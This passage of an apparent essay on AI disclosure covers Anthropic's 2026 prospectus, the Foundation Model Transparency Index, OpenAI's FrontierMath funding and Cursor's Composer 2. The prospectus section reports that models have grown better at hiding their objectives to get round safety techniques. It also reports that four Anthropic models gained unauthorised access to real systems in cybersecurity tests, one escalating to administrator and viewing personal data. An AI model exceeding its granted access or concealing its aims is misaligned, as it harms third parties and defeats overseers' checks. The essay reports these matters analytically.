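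Another commissioner, Hester Peirce, worried that companies would set up pointless AI oversight committees just to have something to report. The D&O Diary's *SEC Investor Advisory Committee Recommends AI-Related Disclosure Guidelines* (2025), a blog post about the meeting, by contrast criticizes the proposal for asking too little, because it would not expressly require companies to disclose the risks of using AI or the effects of AI used by others. The post cites a lawsuit against Reddit, whose investors say the company played down the harm from Google's use of AI.

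Presto's case gives Atkins some support, since the SEC could act on both the hidden supplier and the exaggerated abilities without a special AI rule. It is weaker evidence that investors can rely on existing rules, because they learned the truth only after an investigation began. The committee's proposal might not have helped them either, since none of its three recommendations expressly asks a company to name its AI supplier. A direct question about suppliers would have been harder for Presto to avoid, but nobody was formally responsible for checking its filings, so the company might still have answered wrongly.

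## Anthropic's 2026 prospectus

Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, first offered shares to the public in 2026. To do this, a company must file Form S-1, a registration statement whose main part is a prospectus for investors, with the SEC. Anthropic (2026) submitted a confidential draft on 1 June and published the statement on 26 October, and its shares began trading on 19 November. The prospectus contains both producer and content disclosure, so it's a good test of Atkins's view that the existing rules already cover what investors need to know about AI.

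### Who controls the company

The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes five classes of shares.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Financial value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public shareholders and others | One per share | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |
| F | A company belonging to the seven co-founders | 50.1 percent of the total in general shareholder votes | None |
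| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects a majority of the board | None |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters only | None |

The trust is a group of trustees with no financial interest in Anthropic. It is meant to help the company balance profit against its stated purpose of developing AI for the long-term benefit of humanity. The founders have the deciding vote on most other matters, including who fills the remaining board seats, even if every public shareholder votes against them.

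The trust was already public knowledge. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) explained that the trust would choose one of five directors at first and eventually three. The founders' voting power was new information. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026) reported in September that no public document gave their voting terms. PitchBook (2026) had not known whether the trust would keep its status after the share sale.

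In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) concludes from the full document that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. If so, the trust's majority on the board is a weaker check than it appears from the cover. Either way, investors can learn from the prospectus exactly who has to answer to them, and that they cannot vote those people out. Unhappy shareholders can still sell, or sue if the prospectus was misleading.

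### Suppliers and computing power

Anthropic left the total of its spending commitments blank in October. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, estimated the computing commitments at $750 billion, and Mowshowitz estimated them at roughly $800 billion. On 2 November Anthropic amended the statement to give a total of about $895.4 billion, nearly all of it for computing and infrastructure, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. The total includes deals signed after September, so the earlier estimates may have been reasonable. About $121.3 billion of it is for Google's cloud service.

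Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, reports that the contracts attached to the statement let Google make $30 billion of its funding depend on Anthropic's revenue, and that Amazon agreed to limit its stake to 12 percent. Anthropic (2026) announced that Google and Broadcom were also among seven technology companies that bought about $26 billion of Class N shares alongside the public offering. Anthropic's investors can see which suppliers it depends on and that some of them also help to fund it, whereas Presto's investors had to ask who built its product.

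SpaceX, which develops AI and rents out computing capacity, had already disclosed part of this information by reporting in its own prospectus how much Anthropic was paying it each month. In June, before Anthropic's statement was public, Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* described a competitor's filing as the source for Anthropic's largest known contract. PitchBook also noted that the SpaceX contract had a 90-day termination clause. Amazon disclosed in its quarterly report that it had raised the value of its Anthropic shares by billions of dollars.

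SpaceX and Amazon were informing their own investors, even if Anthropic might have preferred to keep the information private. But this kind of disclosure reveals only relationships large enough to matter to the company filing the report. The advertising company in the hypothetical senator case would probably be too small a customer to appear in its model developer's accounts.

These figures also provide little information about any particular model. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) gives the cost for the whole company in the first half of the year, which nobody could divide among the Claude models without more information. Spending is also a poor measure of the number of operations. In the third quarter Anthropic spent $5 billion on short-term computing contracts, which cost it significantly more than comparable capacity under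 multi-year contracts. Two identical training runs could therefore cost very different amounts. In December Anthropic said that outside estimates of its models' training compute had usually been too high.

No SEC rule specifically requires a company to disclose a model's training compute or data sources, so it has to include them only if they are material to investors. Some information about Anthropic's training data has come out in court instead. AllMind's list of public records includes a $450 million settlement payment in *Bartz*, which authors brought over Anthropic's use of pirated books.

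### Warnings and incidents

Mills counted 69,800 words in the section on risks. The next longest in the comparison, from the quantum computing company Quantinuum, had 50,400, and the one Meta published when it went public had 15,600.

Many of the warnings concern what Claude might do. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that Anthropic's models write a large and growing share of its code and increasingly carry out its research, including safety research. A model with the wrong aims could undermine that work. Models have also become better at getting around some safety techniques, such as by hiding their objectives. Anthropic warns that it may become less able to measure whether their aims match its own.

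According to Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*, Anthropic warns that it is unclear when an AI agent's actions legally bind the organisation that uses it, and whether contracts that limit liability will hold up. Even if everyone knew which organisation was running an agent, a court might still have to decide whether it was responsible.

Anthropic also reported that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. One of them used a password it had found to become an administrator, collected more login details, changed system settings and looked at somebody's personal information. Anthropic found no evidence that the models had pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks or tried to evade oversight.

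The description of the break-ins is more useful than most of the warnings because it is specific enough to be proved wrong. If it were materially wrong, people who bought shares could sue under section 11, whereas it would be very hard to prove that a sentence about what AI "could" do was false. As with Presto's hidden workers, outsiders could not have discovered the break-ins just by testing the product.

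Anthropic's liability depends on what the statement contains when it takes effect, so the company has a strong reason to keep it up to date. In October, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration in its AI development until afterwards. The blogger P.M. Carpenter quotes this passage in *Anthropic’s IPO statement* (2026). A week later, Anthropic added that it might "imminently" meet its own definition of dramatically faster progress caused by AI. That definition comes from its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, and Rijo explains that meeting it would trigger extra safety rules.

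Rijo describes the amendment as an update to the accounts, not a response to comments from SEC staff. The SEC normally waits at least 20 business days after a registration takes effect before it publishes its correspondence with the company. Anthropic's registration took effect on 18 November, so any letters should appear in mid-December at the earliest.

### Did Anthropic play down the risk of extinction?

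Anthropic tells investors that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Mills calls the risk section unusually candid and says that no company in modern history has gone to such extremes. Mowshowitz, by contrast, thinks Anthropic mentions extinction only briefly and in the passive voice, treats most problems with controlling AI as ordinary, and plays down both the danger and how much it would give up for safety.

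Mills compares the prospectus with those of other companies, few of which mention the end of humanity, while Mowshowitz compares it with what people at Anthropic say elsewhere. Nolan reports that Dario Amodei, the chief executive, has put the chance of AI destroying humanity at between 10 and 25 percent. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* notes that an Anthropic employee put it above 10 percent in September. Someone who read only that AI "could pose" such a risk might think the chance was one in a million.

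Leaving such numbers out is defensible because they are personal guesses that no auditor can check, and investors could already find Amodei's estimate in the press. Extinction is also a strange risk to explain to investors in particular, since buying another company's shares would not protect them.

That defence doesn't answer Mowshowitz's point about how much Anthropic would give up for safety. This is a question about the company's conduct, and it matters to shareholders because delaying a model could cost them money. Anthropic does admit that its success depends largely on having the best models, and that their abilities may advance faster than its safety measures. An investor can learn from this that having the best models may conflict with keeping them safe, but not which one Anthropic would choose.

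### Costs to everyone else

Bhaskar Chakravorti, the dean of global business at Tufts University's Fletcher School, makes a different complaint in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* (2026). He accepts that Anthropic warned investors with "unusual zeal", but objects that the filing describes job losses, rogue agents and catastrophes as possible costs to Anthropic and leaves out the harm to the people who would lose their jobs or suffer the catastrophe.

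As an alternative, Chakravorti points to a register of 103 AI risks, compiled with Oxfam, which records who was harmed. Its cases include a person in the Netherlands wrongly flagged by a fraud algorithm, a Polish doctor whose skills declined after relying on AI, and a Kenyan worker who had to label disturbing material. Chakravorti wants Anthropic to publish a "Public Risk Statement" covering harms like these. The statement would explain, among other things, who checks an AI system's work and whether they have the time, records and authority to overrule it.

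The examples don't show that Anthropic hid anything. The Dutch case came to light before Anthropic sold any products, and the Kenyan workers were labelling material for OpenAI. It would be odd for Anthropic to answer for either in its prospectus. Chakravorti has a better case on omissions that concern Anthropic's own products. The prospectus mentions overreliance on AI only once and the loss of workers' skills not at all, although Anthropic expects its models to take over more and more work.

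Anthropic warns that the whole insurance industry might not have enough capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Shareholders can lose no more than the value of their shares. If the damage exceeded what Anthropic and its insurers could pay, the victims would bear the rest, and a shareholder's calculation of risk would not include that loss.

The usual reply is that a prospectus has legal force because it serves the narrow purpose of informing investors. Section 11 applies to it, but not to a report the company publishes voluntarily. Journalists and campaigners also benefit because they can read it, and most of what the public now knows about Anthropic's voting structure and contracts comes from it.

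This is a good defence of the prospectus, but it doesn't answer Chakravorti's main point. People outside the company can read about a risk to themselves but can't question anyone about it. The warnings may even help Anthropic more than they help those people. Ben-Shahar and Schneider argued that disclosure can protect a business from later complaints, and an investor who lost money after an AI disaster would struggle to claim that Anthropic had hidden the danger. But Anthropic also warns that its public statements about AI risks could be used against it in court.

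The warnings do not seem to have deterred many investors. *Anthropic sets IPO range valuing it at up to $1.4 trillion* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic expected to sell its shares for between $70 and $78. It sold them for $83. Buyers may have already known about the risks, or decided that the likely profits justified them. People who own no shares but might be harmed by Claude had no comparable decision to make.

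As a public benefit corporation under Delaware law, Anthropic must balance its shareholders' financial interests against its public purpose and the interests of people its conduct materially affects. It must also report periodically on how it has served those people. Chakravorti complains that Anthropic's reports so far describe its efforts, not the results. A Public Risk Statement could include the results, but Delaware allows only shareholders with a large enough stake to sue over whether the company has struck the right balance, so the people the statement was about would still need someone else to act on it.

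## What AI companies disclose by choice: the Foundation Model Transparency Index

Anthropic's prospectus gave investors little information about how the company trained any particular Claude model. Most of what outsiders know about how AI models are trained comes from system cards and similar documents, and until recently developers could choose what to include in them. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* quotes the 2025 Claude 4 system card, in which Anthropic described its training data as "a proprietary mix" of public web pages, material from third parties and paid contractors, conversations with users who had opted in, and data it had generated itself. Anthropic did not name the third parties or disclose how much data it used.

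The Foundation Model Transparency Index compares what developers publish and gives each one a score out of 100. A foundation model is a large model that people can adapt to many uses, such as Claude or the models behind ChatGPT. Researchers at Stanford and other American universities have published three editions, in October 2023, May 2024 and December 2025.

### How the scoring works

The index consists of 100 yes-or-no questions, called indicators, each worth one point. In the latest edition, 34 cover the resources used to build the model (such as data and computing power), 30 cover the model itself, and 36 cover how people use it and what the developer does about problems. Each question comes with a sample answer that would earn the point. For data size, a developer has to give a figure such as 3 trillion tokens.

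For *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) contacted 23 companies. Seven sent in reports, which could include previously unpublished information. The team wrote reports on six more from the companies' own websites and documents, using an AI agent to help with the search. The team did not score the other ten. Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia were among those that declined to take part, and one company's team was too busy to write a report.

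Two researchers scored every answer separately. They agreed on 89.4 percent of the scores and settled the rest by discussion. Companies could then correct their scores or add information, which raised the average score by almost 10 points.

The scoring can be strict. Anthropic earned a point for naming its web crawler, ClaudeBot, and explaining how websites can block it. It earned no point for its licensed data, which it called proprietary, adding that "disclosing licensed data sources does not necessarily make the development more responsible". It also lost a point for describing its data cleaning methods as "including" deduplication and classification, because this left open whether there were others.

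In other places the scoring is lenient. A company that trains its model on someone else's computers may not know how much energy it used, but it can still earn the point by admitting this and naming the supplier that has the figure. This is reasonable because it tells people whom to ask, but it means a high score doesn't always show that a company disclosed much information.

### Why the average fell

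The 13 companies in the 2025 edition averaged 40.69, compared with 58 in 2024. IBM got 95, the highest score in any edition, while xAI and the image company Midjourney tied for last with 14. In July 2026, the 2025 edition was still the latest on the index's website. It covers models current in May 2025, such as Claude 4 and OpenAI's o3, so the scores may not reflect what the companies publish now.

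The fall is partly due to changes in the test. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* used the same 100 indicators as the first edition, but only nine stayed the same in 2025. Of the rest, 55 were new, and the team produced the other 36 by rewriting, splitting or merging old ones. Many indicators became harder to meet. For example, earlier editions gave a point for any clear description of several capabilities, even one as vague as "text generation". In 2025, a developer had to list the abilities it had specifically targeted in the later stages of training.

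The set of companies also changed. The average for the nine that appear in both editions fell only from about 55 to 49, and the rest of the overall fall came from the change in companies. The five that dropped out after 2024 had averaged about 63, while the four that replaced them (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged 21.5.

Some companies did become more secretive. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider in 2024 but named no provider in 2025. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, reported its training compute as 6 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations, then stopped giving a figure. Harder questions can't explain either change, because both companies had disclosed this kind of information before. Meta released no technical report for its Llama 4 model, and Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) notes that Google was late to release the model card (a document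 similar to a system card) for Gemini 2.5.

### Comparing the two kinds of disclosure

The index does not divide its indicators into producer and content disclosure, but the published scores make it possible to do so. The calculation here uses this rule:

- **Producer disclosure** covers indicators about what the developer built the model from. There are 27 of these: 12 on how it acquired data, 5 on the properties of the data, 9 on compute (including energy use), and 1 on any earlier models from which it derived this one.
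- **Content disclosure** covers indicators about what the finished model can do, including the harm it could cause, and how anyone tested this. There are 9: 4 on capabilities and 5 on risks.

The other 64 mostly cover topics such as training methods, terms of use and how the company enforces its rules. The table converts Wan and colleagues' percentages for each group of indicators back into points.

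| Company | Overall score | Producer points (out of 27) | Content points (out of 9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 95 | 27 | 8 |
| Writer | 72 | 19 | 4 |
| AI21 Labs | 66 | 14 | 6 |
| Anthropic | 46 | 4 | 4 |
| Google | 41 | 5 | 2 |
| Amazon | 39 | 3 | 4 |
| OpenAI | 35 | 1 | 4 |
| DeepSeek | 32 | 8 | 3 |
| Meta | 31 | 8 | 3 |
| Alibaba | 26 | 5 | 2 |
| Mistral | 18 | 0 | 1 |
| Midjourney | 14 | 0 | 0 |
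| xAI | 14 | 1 | 1 |

Together the companies earned 95 of 351 possible producer points and 42 of 117 possible content points:

producer: 95 / (13 × 27) = 27 percent

content: 42 / (13 × 9) = 36 percent

The gap between average producer disclosure and average content disclosure is only 9 points across all the companies. Without IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, it is 14 points, with averages of 13 percent for producer disclosure and 27 percent for content disclosure. OpenAI has the most lopsided record, with almost half the available content points and only one producer point.

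The direction of the result doesn't depend much on the rule. Counting all 34 indicators on resources as producer disclosure, including those on training methods and cost, again gives 27 percent. A broader definition of content disclosure would widen the gap. Adding the indicators on how the model is supposed to behave and on safeguards for users, one of which covers ways to detect AI-generated content, would raise the content average to 54 percent.

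Four of the nine content indicators cover claims, and the other five cover ways to check claims. Of the 13 companies, twelve published capability test results, nine listed the risks they had considered, seven listed the abilities they had trained for, and four published risk test results when they released the model. Together, the companies scored 32 of 52 possible points on these four indicators, or 62 percent. Wan and colleagues write in their summary that companies tend to disclose evaluations of both capabilities and risks, but this tendency is much stronger for capabilities.

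The other five indicators cover checking, and companies earned only 10 of 65 points on them, or 15 percent. Two companies released the code and prompts that outsiders would need to repeat their capability tests. Only IBM did so for its risk tests. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the test questions, which matters because a model that has already seen the answers can score highly without having the ability being tested. The last two indicators cover whether companies name outside evaluators.

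Companies publish claims about their models far more readily than facts about what they used to build them, and they are least willing to let anyone check those claims. A buyer choosing between two models may still find the test scores useful, but someone trying to prove that a developer exaggerated would need the code, the prompts and the overlap figures.

The index has only nine content indicators, so one point changes a company's content score by 11 percentage points, and small differences between companies mean little. Every indicator also has the same weight, although a company's training compute may matter more than the name of its crawler. The index has no indicator on who funds the developer or the tests the developer uses, so OpenAI's undisclosed funding of FrontierMath, a mathematics test, would not have lowered its score.

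### Why companies prefer to publish test scores

Good test results help to sell a model, but risk results may help someone who suffers harm to sue the developer. Wan and colleagues suggest this is why companies publish fewer risk results.

A detailed list of training data sources could show copyright owners whether they have a claim against the developer. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the *Bartz* copyright case, and other developers are fighting similar lawsuits. In the index, only IBM disclosed its main licensed sources, which suggests that companies are cautious even about data they have paid for.

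Companies usually give trade secrecy as their reason for not disclosing compute. Google told the team that the number of operations, combined with a model's size, architecture and a summary of its data, could reveal the company's approach to competitors. It added that "bad actors" could use the same facts to reverse-engineer the model and find security weaknesses.

The worry about competitors is plausible, but security is harder to accept as a general reason for not disclosing, because Google and Anthropic both disclosed how they protect their models from theft. Wan and colleagues think companies can describe such measures in the detail the index requires with little or no loss of security.

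Some companies have a commercial reason to disclose more about how they made their models. IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs sell mainly to businesses, which take on some of the risk when they build a product on someone else's model. IBM advertises its Granite models by warning that some other models were "trained on pirated data". But selling to businesses isn't enough by itself to make a company disclose more. Amazon, which the index puts in the same category, earned only 3 of the 27 producer points.

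Wan and colleagues conclude that disclosure is largely a matter of choice, since current conditions neither force companies to disclose anything nor prevent them from disclosing almost everything. They are right, but some companies have more to lose by disclosing than others. IBM estimated the total cost of its Granite 3 8B model at $10 million, and Writer put the cost of its own model at $7 million to $8 million. Competitors would probably gain more from the details of a leading model, and the developers thought to use the most compute are also the most secretive about it. IBM's score shows that a company can answer these questions, but not that OpenAI could answer them with as little to lose.

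Releasing a model for anyone to download does not solve the problem either. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba released their models in the index this way, and none earned more than 8 producer points. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the training data information that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. Mozilla did this analysis in August 2026, more than a year after the index's models were current.

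Companies may soon have less choice about what they disclose. The EU requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, and California has a similar law, which xAI has challenged. The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index matched its indicators to the EU's template and predicts that the EU requirement will raise scores in the next edition.

### Published, but is it true?

The index drew criticism as soon as it appeared. In *How the Foundation Model Transparency Index Distorts Transparency*, Lambert, Gyges and Biderman (2023) objected that the first edition defined transparency in a way that suited technology companies and measured how well a company had documented a commercial product. Lambert prefers to define transparency as "openness in good faith". The critique was also published by EleutherAI, a research group that builds open models and so has its own interest in how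 transparency is defined.

A more general weakness is that the scorers check whether a company has published a sufficiently specific statement, not whether the statement is true. They accept only the company's own communications as evidence, so a false claim on an official website can earn a point, while an accurate newspaper report on the same subject cannot. For example, Presto Automation's claim that its drive-through system ran on "our technology" might have earned a point.

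The 2025 edition partly answers this. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that earlier editions gave points for disclosures that weren't useful, and they tightened the questions in response. They now count a test as reproducible only if its code and prompts are open. If a company meets that standard, outsiders can find out whether its test results are false. The change helps much less with producer disclosure. A developer could misreport its training compute by a factor of ten, and outsiders would struggle to prove it without access to its records.

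Another reason for caution about IBM's score is that almost all of its answers copied the format of the samples the team provided. Part of its 31-point rise since 2024 may therefore come from learning what the scorers wanted, though IBM still had to supply the facts. The Stanford centre that runs the index has partnerships with IBM and Google, but the team reports that these did not affect the scoring.

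The index's team hopes that journalists, customers, investors and policymakers will use the information, and reports that the first edition influenced the transparency requirements in the EU's AI Act. The index has also led companies to publish more. In 2024 they released new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each. This is good evidence that a public score can change what companies disclose, but it doesn't show that a customer chose a different model or a regulator opened an investigation because of that information.

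The process resembles accountability in Bovens's sense because named companies answer researchers' questions and the researchers judge the answers in public. But companies can refuse to answer, and more are doing so. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that 74 percent of the companies contacted in 2024 agreed to write reports, compared with 30 percent in 2025. The consequences of refusing vary. Mistral stopped submitting reports, but the team still scored it, and its score fell by 37 points. Microsoft, which the 2024 edition also covered, declined to take part and received no score.

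## OpenAI's undisclosed funding of the FrontierMath test

The transparency index does not cover who paid for the tests that developers cite. OpenAI paid for one of the best known, the mathematics test FrontierMath, and had access to most of its problems and solutions. The public learned about the funding on the day OpenAI announced a record score, and about the access a month later.

### How the funding came out

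Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, introduced FrontierMath in November 2024. More than 60 mathematicians had written problems for it, and a typical problem would take a specialist several hours. A model must submit a final answer that software can check, and it gets no partial credit. Epoch used only new, unpublished problems so that the answers could not already be in a model's training data.

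Epoch did not name its funder when it launched FrontierMath. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its new o3 model had solved 25.2 percent of the problems, when no earlier model had solved more than about 2 percent. The same day, Epoch added a footnote to its research paper. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* quotes it in full: "We gratefully acknowledge OpenAI for their support in creating the benchmark." Readers could not tell from the footnote whether OpenAI had paid for the whole test or what it had received in return.

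In January 2025 an Epoch contractor complained on the forum LessWrong that mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about OpenAI's role. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, apologised and acknowledged that OpenAI had access to "a large fraction" of the problems and solutions (Meyer, 2025, *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal*). Epoch then explained the terms in a blog post.

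### What the contract said

Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them all. OpenAI also had the solutions, except for 50 that Epoch would withhold. Epoch could test any company's models and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else. Google and Anthropic therefore could not study the test as OpenAI could.

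The contract also barred Epoch from publicly disclosing OpenAI's involvement without permission. Epoch asked for permission before the November launch but received it only in time for the o3 announcement. In effect, OpenAI decided when readers learned that it had paid for a test that would measure its own models.

The contract did allow Epoch to tell the mathematicians that an AI company was sponsoring the work, but Epoch told only some of them and did not name the company. The mathematicians had signed agreements to keep the problems secret, and according to the LessWrong post, most expected only Epoch to use their work. Anyone who would have refused to help OpenAI had no opportunity to do so. Epoch was partly responsible for this, and it accepted that its communication should have been "more systematic and transparent".

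### Why Epoch held some problems back

A developer that has the answers to a test can train its model on them. Less obviously, it can try many versions of the model on the test and keep whichever scores best, which fits the model to the problems without training it on them.

OpenAI had promised Epoch not to train on the problems, but only verbally. Nat McAleese, an OpenAI researcher, went further and said publicly that the company had not used FrontierMath to guide o3's development. Outsiders could not check either statement.

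Epoch can run a partial check with a holdout, a set of problems whose solutions only Epoch has. It can compare a model's score on the holdout with its score on problems whose solutions the developer also has. If the model scores much higher on the second set and the two sets are equally hard, the developer may have used its access.

This check was not available when OpenAI announced its result. Besiroglu's first reply suggested that a holdout already existed, but Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, said that Epoch was still developing it. The economist Paul Romer called the messaging "muddled". In *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, he wanted Epoch to test o3 on problems that nobody at OpenAI had seen, and objected that OpenAI would own the text of even the held-back problems. The objection is reasonable because a company with the questions could hire mathematicians to answer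 them. That would take deliberate effort, though, while a company with the solutions could misuse them almost by accident.

### Was the score accurate?

Glazer believed that OpenAI had reported its score accurately, but said that Epoch could not vouch for it without an independent test. OpenAI released o3 in April 2025. In Epoch's own test, published on 18 April (Crouse, 2025, *OpenAI's o3*), the released model solved about 10 percent of the problems.

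That is less than half the announced score, but it does not show that OpenAI made the score up. In December Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, had said that o3 passed 25 percent in "aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning that the model used a great deal of computing power to answer the questions. The released version was different, and OpenAI's Wenda Zhou said the company had optimised it for cost and speed, according to Candid.Technology. Epoch also used a newer set of 290 problems, while the November version had 180, and it suggested that OpenAI might have given o3 better supporting software. OpenAI's December results also included a lower score that roughly matched Epoch's, BusinessGhana notes, though the headlines were about the higher one.

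Epoch AI compared the scores that developers reported on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, with the scores it measured itself. Most were close, and Epoch concluded that systematic overestimation was rare. This makes an invented score for o3 less likely, but the December figure remains unconfirmed because Epoch tested a different version of o3 in April.

Epoch AI later checked directly whether access helped a newer OpenAI model, GPT-5.4 Pro. *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports the model's scores separately for problems whose solutions OpenAI had and problems whose solutions Epoch had held back. Tiers 1 to 3 are the main test, and Tier 4 is a smaller set of research-level problems that OpenAI commissioned later.

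| Part of the test | Solved when OpenAI had the solutions | Solved when Epoch held them back |
|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1 to 3 | 52% of 237 problems | 42% of 53 problems |
| Tier 4 | 25% of 28 problems | 55% of 20 problems |

On the main test, the model did better on problems for which OpenAI had the solutions, but on Tier 4 it did much worse on such problems. Neither difference is statistically significant, but the comparison is too small to rule out a modest advantage. With only 53 held-back problems in Tiers 1 to 3, a gap would need to be about 15 percentage points to be significant by the usual standard.

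FrontierMath also contained errors unrelated to OpenAI's funding. In June 2026 Epoch released a second version after a review found errors in 42 percent of the problems. Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12. Scores rose for all models and their ranking stayed similar, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The original scores had therefore understated what models could do, including models from companies that had never seen the problems. Readers would not have learned of these errors from full disclosure of the funding.

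### Was it comparable with other scores?

An accurate score can still give a misleading comparison. When Chen contrasted o3's 25 percent with the 2 percent of "all offerings out there", he set an internal version run at great expense against products that people could already use. Some of the gap came from a better model and some from more computing power, and the two scores do not show how much came from each.

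The difference still mattered after o3's release. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) cites Epoch's figures from September 2025, in which GPT-5 scored highest at 24.83 percent and o3 was behind four other models. Anyone who compared OpenAI's December figure with those scores would have concluded that the older o3 was better than GPT-5.

An honest score from an independent test may still not be comparable with other scores. For *AI co-mathematician* (2026), Epoch tested a research system on FrontierMath's Tier 4, entering the problems itself so that the system's developers could not see them. The system solved 23 of 48, a record at the time. Its developers could not have tuned it to the problems during the test, but they had set no limit on how much text it could generate, while Epoch's standard test stops a model at a million tokens.

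Scores can also change after publication. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it reported a Tier 4 score of 97.6 percent alongside rivals' scores. Forlini (2026) found in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics* that the score listed for Anthropic's Fable 5.1 fell from 87.8 to 78 percent within hours and was 83 percent the next day. The current Tier 4 has 41 private problems, so these figures correspond to 36, 32 and 34 correct answers. OpenAI told Forlini that results on most tests vary by a few percentage points with the exact setup, and that it had made corrections to give its best estimates. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads research on tests at Snorkel AI, was not surprised by late changes but wanted companies to explain what they had changed.

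### Could readers judge it?

In December 2024, a reader who knew only that FrontierMath's problems were unpublished had good reason to trust o3's score more than most benchmark scores, because it seemed that the model could not have been trained on the answers. Once the terms of OpenAI's access were public, the same reader would want to know what OpenAI had done with the solutions and how o3 would perform on problems OpenAI could not have prepared it for.

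The funder's name alone was not enough to raise those questions. From 20 December until the forum post in January, anyone who read the footnote knew that OpenAI had supported the test, but not that it owned the problems or had their solutions. A sponsor that never sees a test's answers has little opportunity to distort the result. Disclosing political donors has a similar limit, since a donor's name does not show what the donor got for the money.

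Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of claims about human-level AI, told Fortune that OpenAI's presentation of o3 was "manipulative and disgraceful" and had made the company look closer to human-level AI than it was. He also asked OpenAI to disclose how far it had trained on the material, directly or indirectly. That request was fairer than his criticism, because the funding and access justified asking for evidence but didn't show that OpenAI had cheated.

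In this case, OpenAI's score was content disclosure, and outsiders could not properly assess it until Epoch made a producer disclosure about who had paid for the test and who could see the answers. That disclosure did not establish whether the score was true or comparable, which required independent tests and details of how OpenAI had run its own.

Epoch came closer than OpenAI to being accountable in Bovens's sense. After contributors and other forum users questioned it in public, Epoch explained itself, apologised and changed its rules. OpenAI had controlled the timing of the disclosure, and had not answered Fortune's question about training when Meyer published his article. All of this depended on a contractor who knew enough about the project to complain.

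### Disclosure since 2025

Epoch promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they agreed to take part, and to publish the same information without being asked. Its later reports of results suggest that it has kept the second promise. When it tested several models on Tier 4 in 2025, it stated that OpenAI had 28 of the 48 problems and their solutions, and the GPT-5.4 report gave exact numbers for every part of the test.

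Epoch AI's current results pages also disclose the arrangement. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* states that OpenAI funded the test and has exclusive access to "a subset" of it, and links to a conflict of interest statement. The page for Tiers 1 to 3 has the same wording. "A subset" is accurate but could mislead readers, because in the first version of Tiers 1 to 3, OpenAI had all 290 private problems and the solutions to 82 percent of them.

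Other publishers have passed the information on. Our World in Data's chart *Share of FrontierMath problems solved correctly by AI models* (2026) discloses the funding and the exclusive access, and notes that OpenAI's own models are among those tested. *Thinking Machines* (2025), a survey of mathematical reasoning in AI, calls the o3 result "somewhat controversial" and explains why.

OpenAI has disclosed less in its advertising. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch announcement, reports a 98 percent score on FrontierMath Tier 4 in its first paragraph. Neither that paragraph nor the test's row in the results table mentions that OpenAI paid for the test or has access to part of it. The announcement also quotes Greg Burnham of Epoch on the model's importance for science, without mentioning beside the quotation that OpenAI has funded Epoch's work. OpenAI's access probably gave Astra no great advantage,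 since Astra got all but one of the 41 problems right and Anthropic's Fable 5 had already reached 88 percent without access. But a customer who reads only the announcement knows no more about the funding than o3's first audience did.

For a newer test, Epoch AI chose 68 mathematical problems that nobody had solved as of August 2026, so neither a sponsor nor a model could have had the solutions in advance. That protection will weaken as people publish solutions and developers train models on them. Epoch therefore plans to leave out any problem solved before a model's training data ends and compare models on the rest.

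## Cursor's Composer 2 and its unnamed base model

When OpenAI announced its FrontierMath score, readers did not know what the company had received for funding the test. In March 2026, customers of the coding tool Cursor did not even know which company had made the base model for the one they were using.

Cursor is a program in which AI models write and edit software. Its maker, the San Francisco company Anysphere, is usually called Cursor too. On 19 March it launched Composer 2, its own coding model. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2* described the model as "frontier-level at coding" and credited its improvement over the previous version to "our first continued pretraining run". Continued pretraining means giving an existing model more general training, in this case mostly on code. A specialist could therefore guess that Cursor had started from another model, but the post did not name it.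 The results table listed only Composer models, so readers could not see how well the starting model performed on its own.

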